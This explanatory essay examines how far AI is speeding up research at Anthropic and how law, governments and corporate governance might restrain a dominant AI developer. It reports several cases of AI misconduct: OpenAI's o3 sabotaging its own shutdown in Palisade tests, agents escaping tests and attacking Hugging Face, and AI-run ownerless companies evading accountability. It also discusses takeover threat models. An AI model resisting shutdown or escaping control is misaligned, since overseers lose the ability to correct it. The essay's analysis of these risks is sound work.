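Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not an independent measurement. Two readings also fit very different futures. Taking February's share as 1%:

- if the share keeps rising in a straight line, Claude leads half the work by about February 2027 and 90% by the end of that year;
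- if it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technology often does, Claude leads half by October 2026 and 90% by early 2027.

The economics writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be in charge of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by December 2027, thezvi reports. A straight-line projection gives similar dates. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the last tenth of research may be much harder to hand over to AI than the first.

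Even if Claude leads a project, research as a whole may not go much faster. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company held this view with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and could no longer measure improvement. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

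METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

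METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed:

- progress runs at 2 times the old rate, and AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1;
- without AI, progress would run at 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 times the old rate;
- AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

That is slightly short of a doubling caused by AI alone, but a doubling is well within the uncertainty. In its separate review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's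 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The August statement that research had not doubled in pace is therefore no longer strong evidence against a doubling.

The newer finding has weaknesses too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The estimate also depends on how analysts draw the trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods, and only 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

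Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a broader objection in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). On his reading, models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat even as benchmark scores rose. The November evidence about judgment fits his doubts quite well. Naam wrote before METR published its findings, which also cover unreleased models. Including those models raised the estimated speedup only modestly, from 1.7 times to 1.9 times. The lower figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

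Employees' own impressions are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model felt about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had doubted that employees were even four times as productive, if that meant doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

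The bottleneck formula from earlier shows how a 12-fold speedup in some work could only double the overall pace. If AI makes staff 12 times as fast at a share p of their work, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/12), which equals 2 when p is about 55%. The other 45% might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run.

METR has also tested whether agents can do AI research alone. It asked six models to speed up a highly optimized program for training a small language model. People working on the same project had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. Each AI run could spend up to $10,000, yet the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained only about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy about 4%. The agents were better value than people only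 on budgets up to about $3,300. These were not the newest models, but the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

### When the loop would sustain itself

Faster research doesn't automatically lead to an explosion, because discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose that AI does all the research, that each step of progress doubles the amount of research it can do, and that the next step takes k times as much research as the last. Each step then takes k/2 times as long as the one before. If the first step takes 12 months:

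- with k = 2.5, the next steps take 15 and about 19 months, so progress slows down;
- with k = 2, every step takes 12 months;
- with k = 1.5, the next steps take 9, about 7 and about 5 months, and all later steps together would fit within four years.

The last case can't continue indefinitely, because shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would eventually slow it. But a modest change in k can turn a loop that fades into one that runs away, and nobody has measured k well. Whitfill and Cunningham discussed a formal version of this problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (METR, July 2026).

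METR's investigators saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months, but they weren't confident in this conclusion and had changed their minds several times about individual bottlenecks. People also still make the most important contributions at Anthropic, so the loop is incomplete. A speedup of about two could therefore be the start of an explosion or the effect of a useful tool whose benefits will level off.

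### What a three-month lead is worth

Cotra's argument about one company's AI overpowering everyone else's requires the same gap in time to become a much larger gap in ability. Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of how much larger. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so a developer three months behind trails by about 4 points. If everyone's progress ran ten times as fast, that developer would trail by about 38 points (150 × 0.25), compared with the gap of about 24 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were released almost two and a half years apart.

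| Pace of progress | One month behind | Three months behind | Four months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year (recent trend) | 1 point | 4 points | 5 points |
| 30 points a year (twice as fast) | 3 points | 8 points | 10 points |
| 150 points a year (ten times as fast) | 13 points | 38 points | 50 points |

At METR's estimate of a doubled pace, a lead of three months is still only a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Cotra's scenario needs something close to the bottom row, far beyond anything METR has found. It also needs the fast period to last. Suppose that the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast for just one month, and that a rival three months behind has the same burst when it reaches the same point:

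- before the burst, the gap is about 4 points;
- during its fast month the leader gains 12.5 points and the rival about 1, so the gap grows to 15;
- the gap stays at 15 for two months, until the rival's own burst begins;
- a month later, it is back to about 4.

A short burst would therefore give the leader about two months with a large advantage, which might be enough to break into a rival's computers but probably not to build an army. If the loop ran at full speed for three months or longer, the gap would reach 38 points and stay there even after the rival's loop started. The gap would grow further if the leader's AI found better methods that the rival didn't discover. Nobody knows how much power a 38-point lead would bring, because the index measures benchmark results, not influence over the world.

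### Whether rivals would catch up

So far, the leading developers have repeatedly overtaken one another. On METR's time-horizon measure, xAI's Grok 4 led in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 passed it the next month. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have stayed roughly four months behind the best closed models, which at the recent pace of progress is about 5 points on Epoch AI's index.

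OpenAI had a large head start in sales with ChatGPT, but its revenue grew three- to fourfold a year while Anthropic's grew about tenfold, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning considerably more than OpenAI. A leader can use its higher revenue to buy more computing power and stay ahead, but this advantage didn't keep OpenAI in the lead.

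Some people nevertheless expect AI to become a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two. They reason that a company with many customers can spread the cost of training a model over all of them. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib reject this idea in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2025), and the market so far supports them. Running models, like training them, takes a great deal of computing power, so costs keep rising with the number of customers, and many customers can easily switch to another model. Cotra's scenario requires one company's AI to improve much faster than everyone else's, which could happen without a natural monopoly, since that company wouldn't have to sell its best model at all.

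Rivals caught up quickly in a period when companies released their best models fairly soon. Rivals could study those models and, as Anthropic's filing suggests, train new ones on their answers. They can't do this with a model that stays inside the company. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR published its report. With progress at twice the old rate, a four-month gap between internal and released models would hide about 10 points of the leader's ability. Rivals may also have unreleased models, so comparing public models could understate or overstate the true gap.

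Knowing how the leader works would still help a rival. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. Employees who change companies take what they know with them, so a new method is hard to keep secret for years. But if AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, a few months of secrecy could be enough for the leader to pull far ahead.

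A rival also needs chips. By the Epoch AI estimates used earlier, OpenAI had nearly three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. This difference may start to matter more. In an article for Forethought, James Tillman argues that some models now keep improving when they spend far more computing power on a problem than they ever did in training. For example, a model that never used more than 100,000 tokens on a problem in training might still benefit from a million. Tillman considers what happens if a developer spends 10^24 operations on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI. With an H100's speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, the earlier middle estimate that chips usefully employ 12% of their capacity, and a rent of $2 an hour:

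- one such problem takes about 1.2 million chip-hours and costs about $2.3 million;
- OpenAI's chips could work through a thousand of them in about 28 days;
- SpaceXAI's would need about 78 days.

Many companies could afford one attempt, but the company with more chips would finish the series 50 days sooner. If the answers improved its next model, it could also start the next series ahead. Tillman expects developers racing for particular results to spend huge amounts this way, and thinks the gains will come most easily in fields where a model can recognize small steps forward.

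No developer is close to having a monopoly on chips. Epoch AI has found that the frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power, so a rival that fell behind could rent more from a cloud company, perhaps with a government's help. SpaceX rents capacity even to its competitors. Being able to rent computing power may keep the race close as long as suppliers are willing to serve everyone. But a leader that expected its advantage to be temporary would have a strong reason to sign exclusive contracts for chips before its rivals could get them.

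## Whether law, governments and company rules could restrain such systems

A developer that pulled far ahead would still need courts to enforce its contracts and police to protect its data centers. AI agents depend on the law even more, because American courts don't treat an AI system as a person. An agent can't own property, sign a contract or sue in its own name. When it rents chips or orders stock, the legal party to the deal is the person or company it acts for, and a government that wants to stop the agent can take action against that party.

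### Companies with no people in them

Legal scholars have found a possible way around this. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), Shawn Bayern argued that existing company law could already give an AI system most of the powers of a legal person. An ordinary corporation wouldn't work well, because Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. But a limited liability company, or LLC, can adopt almost any rules about who makes its decisions. In outline:

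- somebody sets up an LLC and becomes its only member;
- its operating agreement commits it to doing whatever a particular AI system decides;
- the founder puts money into the company and then resigns, which leaves it with no members.

The LLC could keep owning property and signing contracts, and the AI would decide which ones. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but two LLCs might avoid this by owning each other.

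Lynn LoPucki agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies were possible, and found this alarming. He expected criminals to benefit most, since nobody can imprison a company and these companies would have no managers to arrest. He also doubted that states would close the loophole, because they compete for company registrations.

Critics reply that legislators never meant to allow companies without people, and that a judge could refuse to recognize one. Banks also have to check who their customers are, so an ownerless company might be registered but still struggle to open an account. These obstacles are good reasons to think such a company would stay small, but they would stop a petty fraud more reliably than an AI system that could pay someone to pose as the owner.

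Idaho ruled out AI personhood in 2022 and Utah did so in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. A ban on personhood may not affect Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is the LLC. None of these measures would stop a human owner from signing whatever an AI recommends. A corporation-scale AI system inside a bank or an AI developer wouldn't need legal standing, because it could act through that company. The bans therefore matter mainly for AI that has escaped its owners' control.

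### Making AI-run companies answer for themselves

Arbel and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and want the law to create companies for AI to run. They start from the problem of identifying which AI took an action. In their example, an AI assistant asked to speed up a home's internet connection starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. One of the agents then connects the house to a defense contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

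One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate, which the owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could then give other agents narrower permissions. If an agent acted without a certificate, the law wouldn't count the action as the company's. The A-corp's ownership would be public, unlike that of LLCs in many states.

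A-corps would let courts hold a human owner liable when the owner could reasonably have prevented the harm. They would also give the AI something to lose, because an A-corp that had to pay damages would have less money and computing power for its agents' goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the agents to obey the law even if they don't care about it. They also expect AI managers to vet their subordinates carefully, and badly run A-corps to go bankrupt.

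Punishing the company may work better than punishing one copy of a model. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the researchers told them no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests some models care about what happens to their copies. If so, deleting one copy would be a weak threat, and taking money that all the copies share might be a stronger one.

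The threat also depends on how much money there is to take. Suppose that an A-corp could gain $1 million from a fraud that does $10 million of damage, and that courts catch one such fraud in five:

- if it can pay in full, it expects to lose 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million, so the fraud isn't worth it;
- if it owns only $3 million, it expects to lose at most 0.2 × $3 million, or $600,000, so the fraud pays.

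Governments could require small A-corps to carry insurance. A corporation-scale A-corp would have plenty to lose, but officials might hesitate to bankrupt a company that supplied a thousand hospitals. Arbel and colleagues also discuss the objection that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to ignore a court's judgment. The A-corp proposal is therefore most useful for AI agents that are too weak to defy a court, and it would make the kind of firms that form Critch's production web easier to set up.

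### A company that ruled a country

The East India Company is the best-known case of a business that turned commercial strength into political power. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a charter in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its troops won the battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It could then pay for soldiers with taxes as well as trading profits, and use the soldiers to win more territory.

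Britain still had leverage over the East India Company. The company needed Parliament to renew its charter, and in 1772 it ran so short of money that it asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent the money and, in 1773, passed the first law to regulate how the company governed. In 1784 it put the company's political decisions under a government board, and in 1813 it ended most of the company's trading monopoly. The government took over from the company in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's Indian soldiers.

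The British government took over the East India Company 85 years after Parliament first regulated it. It took so long partly because many members of Parliament owned the company's shares and some of its former officials had bought seats. The company's victims also couldn't vote in Britain. During the Bengal famine of 1770, which may have killed several million people, the company went on collecting taxes.

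The precedent supports the view that a state can bring even a very powerful company under control, as long as the company needs something from it. An AI company needs electricity, chips, contracts and permission to operate. But Parliament had decades to act, and it saw how badly the company was governing when the company's soldiers rebelled, a warning that an automated army wouldn't give.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

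In 2026 the US government entered a dispute with Anthropic, a leading AI company, and has so far won most of what it wanted. Anthropic's contracts did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop those restrictions. On 3 March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred the company's products from his department's supply chain.

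He relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about them. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the first law requires the supplier to have had a bad motive, which Anthropic didn't have. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the second law requires only a reasonable fear of risk. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation because it would break the terms of use.

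A federal court ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but found that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

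The case wasn't over by late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for that prediction.

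The Pentagon had the power to exclude Anthropic, but using it did little visible damage to the company's business. Anthropic's sales kept growing, and it sold shares to the public in November while still on the blacklist. The Pentagon could also drop Claude without losing much, because other companies' models were nearly as good. In Cotra's scenario, where one company's AI is far better than everyone else's, a military that dropped it would have nothing comparable to use instead.

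The dispute supports the fear of a government becoming too powerful at least as much as the fear of a company doing so. A company's refusal to help with mass surveillance is one of the human checks that an obedient AI workforce would remove, and two judges accepted the Pentagon's reasons for treating that refusal as a security risk. The government seems willing to accept some limits. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' written limits look similar, so the government's different treatment of them may have had more to do with who would interpret the limits, or with politics.

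### Spending on elections

AI companies and their investors are also trying to influence who regulates them. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 statement. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

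These are large sums in American politics but small ones for the industry. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in about $184 million a day:

- $100 million is about 13 hours of its revenue;
- $20 million is less than three hours.

A corporation-scale AI system could therefore pay for far more political spending than any company does now. Money doesn't reliably win elections, and the two groups' spending currently offsets some of each other's influence. But a candidate who wanted rules that every AI company disliked could expect no help from either group.

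### Laws that officials are already using

The European Union has the strongest powers written specifically for general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a large developer the maximum would be the 3%, which is about 11 days' revenue, or roughly $1.2 billion at OpenAI's third-quarter pace. A company that expected to gain a decisive lead might accept such a fine, so the power to restrict access to a market of about 450 million people is the more serious threat.

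So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, it sent the two companies further questions on 6 November about agents that had escaped from tests. The companies have to report serious incidents and had done so, but she still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That is a bigger problem than secrecy, because under a law that relies on companies' reports, regulators can't learn of incidents the companies haven't noticed.

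Lawyers also disagree about how far the law reaches, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the EU's rules apply mainly to models on the European market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. The most capable AI workforce might never be sold in Europe.

California is using much older laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The office also says the company answered a subpoena with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI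 replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and warned the affected organizations. It also said that every major developer has the same problem. No court has tested the allegations yet.

California's suit against OpenAI is some evidence that governments will confront companies whose money they rely on. AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, but the state still sued. However, the lawsuit came four months after the attack. A court can make a company pay for a broken system or change how it tests the next one, but it can't easily retrieve agents that have already escaped.

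The federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on "super intelligence", the Associated Press reported. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so its main value may be as a public standard to which critics can hold the companies. An auditor that a company can dismiss has less power than one the law requires. OpenAI has backed a legal requirement for annual independent audits and "effective shutdown controls" in California, Broadband Breakfast reports, though Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology has called technical kill switches redundant.

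### Boards and promises

OpenAI and Anthropic both designed unusual boards to keep profit from overriding safety. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up for-profit companies under it to raise money. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so directors of both companies must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose.

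*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that both companies were protecting themselves from the wrong people. It builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why companies gradually abandon their principles. Suppose that a buyer offers a good price for a company and plans to make it more harmful. A small shareholder would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm, but has only a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome:

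- refusing to sell is worth $5,000 / 100,000, or 5 cents, to that shareholder;
- any gain above 5 cents is therefore enough to make selling worthwhile.

Seven co-founders hold a narrow majority of Anthropic's votes on most matters, so a buyer couldn't take over the company in this way. But "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance" argues that "superstakeholders" are a greater threat. These are people and firms that a company can't do without and that also share in its profits. Microsoft and employees with valuable shares used this kind of leverage to bring Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, without a shareholder vote. Anthropic depends just as much on scarce engineers and computing suppliers.

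The trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board is supposed to promote the responsible development of AI. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose one another. When "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance" appeared, two of the first five had left and had not been replaced. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and groups of large long-term shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might well sue if the trustees cost them money, but probably not if the trustees let the company take profitable risks with other people's safety.

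Even if these arrangements fully protect a company from investor pressure, they leave a few insiders in charge. This protection helps keep competition from making the company reckless, but it does much less to prevent concentrated control, because an entrenched board gives outsiders even fewer ways to remove a leader who misuses an AI workforce.

Companies have also changed their promises when they became hard to keep. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026 in a new version of its safety policy. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is plausible, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But any developer that isn't clearly ahead, or doesn't know whether it is, can use the same argument. Companies will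 sometimes accept delay without a binding pledge, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did when they paused some of their training in the summer of 2026 after incidents with their agents. Those pauses lasted weeks, and each company decided when it was safe to resume.

The large companies that might use AI workforces say little in public about who would control those workforces. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked for 24 kinds of AI risk in public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Almost none of the companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power, which a separate panel of 272 experts had ranked among the most severe risks. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination far more often than misalignment (85% versus 15%). The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed at the time, and a company may manage a risk without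 writing about it.

Disclosure rules might help. A study that Saeri and colleagues cite found that when Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European firms. Anthropic gave its blunt warning about misaligned models in a document that securities law required. But concentrated control is harder to report than emissions, because it has no agreed unit and the people writing the report may be the ones gaining power.

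### Which proposal addresses which danger

A remedy for one danger can make the other worse, so it helps to compare the main proposals on both.

| Proposal | Would it stop a few people from taking control? | Would it keep AI under human control? | Who would have to enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate (OpenAI, 2023) | Only if it can inspect governments too | Yes, if inspectors can recognize dangerous AI | A new international authority |
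| Selling every model a company uses internally (Cotra) | Yes, by reducing the leader's advantage | No, and it could help attackers | Governments, with outside checks |
| Training AI to obey the law (Cotra) | Yes, except against people who can change the law | Only if the training works | Governments, with outside checks |
| Checks for secret loyalties | Yes | Partly, since they may also reveal faulty goals | Auditors with access to training |
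| Evaluators inside companies | Partly | Partly | For now, the companies themselves |
| Slower progress | Yes, by keeping leads small | Yes, by giving people more time | All leading developers, or their governments |

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that an international authority should inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Companies could adopt parts of the system voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. It hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make the plan workable. By the earlier estimate, a system that did as much work as Amazon's staff would need about 50,000 H100 chips. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment:

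- the system would draw about 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes;
- a group of 1,000 AI workers on 100 chips would draw only 140 kilowatts, which a single office building could hide.

Inspectors could therefore find the chips for a corporation-scale system fairly easily, but finding out what the chips were doing would be much harder, because the same data center could be answering customers' questions or designing weapons. The nuclear precedent also has limits. International inspectors had access to North Korea's declared sites for years, but the country expelled them and, in 2006, tested a bomb. Governments may also refuse to let rivals inspect their best AI projects. Caroline Zier, who works on national security strategy at OpenAI, has urged caution about what the United States shares in AI talks with China.

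An authority strong enough to overcome that resistance would itself be dangerous. It would know how every leading system worked and could decide who was allowed to build one. Whoever captured it would have an easier route to concentrated control than any company has today. Several countries could share the power to approve its decisions, but then any of them might be able to block action against its own companies. OpenAI argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and might still fail. The inspectorate it proposed would also need a weaker form of that surveillance.

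Cotra is more concerned that one company will keep the best AI to itself. Her rule that companies must offer outsiders any model they use internally would let governments and rivals check the leader's claims. But customers would still have less computing power than the leader if it kept 90% of its chips for its own work, and the company could charge prices that few could afford. Wide access also helps attackers. If one person in a million would use a model to attack hospitals, a company with 5,000 employees probably has no such person on its staff, while a service with 50 million customers can expect to have about 50. A safer version might require companies to sell their best models only to approved buyers, but that again raises the problem of who approves them.

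Her other rule, that companies must train AI to obey the law instead of the company, would be most effective against a chief executive who planned something illegal. An AI that refused to hide a fraud or help with a coup would restore some of the protection that human employees provide. The rule would be less effective against a government that can change the law. Claude's restrictions on surveillance went further than the law, which is why the Pentagon objected to them. A model trained only to follow the law would have had no reason to refuse lawful surveillance. Cotra points out that both rules also need a third party to verify that companies follow them.

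Verifying the second rule means looking for secret loyalties. Companies could let auditors check the training records and the model's internal workings, and could require several people to approve every change to its training. If one employee in twenty would join a plot, three approvers chosen at random would all be willing only about once in 8,000 times (0.05³). But if the chief executive chose the approvers, the requirement would offer almost no protection. Auditors also need access to the model itself, which increases the number of people who could steal it.

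This kind of checking requires someone inside the company. In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show how useful such access can be, but the main weakness was that Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. An evaluator who depends on the company's consent can lose access by being too critical, and can't order anyone to stop. A law could guarantee access and protect evaluators who raise an alarm, though the state would then have informants inside the companies.

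Slowing AI progress is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses the gap between developers. OpenAI's 2023 statement mentioned a yearly limit on AI capability growth, and Amodei has called for companies to coordinate on pace. Because a lead of a few months gives much less advantage when progress is slow, a limit near the recent rate of progress would keep the leader within reach of other developers. It would also give courts and regulators more time to respond. One reader of Cotra's essay asked why people shouldn't try to prevent AI from matching human researchers, since the hardest choices she describes arise only after that.

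A limit on capability needs a reliable way to measure it, and the best models are already too capable for several existing measures. A developer could also keep its public models within the limit while using a stronger one internally. Companies that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from jointly holding back their products, so they would probably need a government's permission. In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States would not be putting on the brakes.
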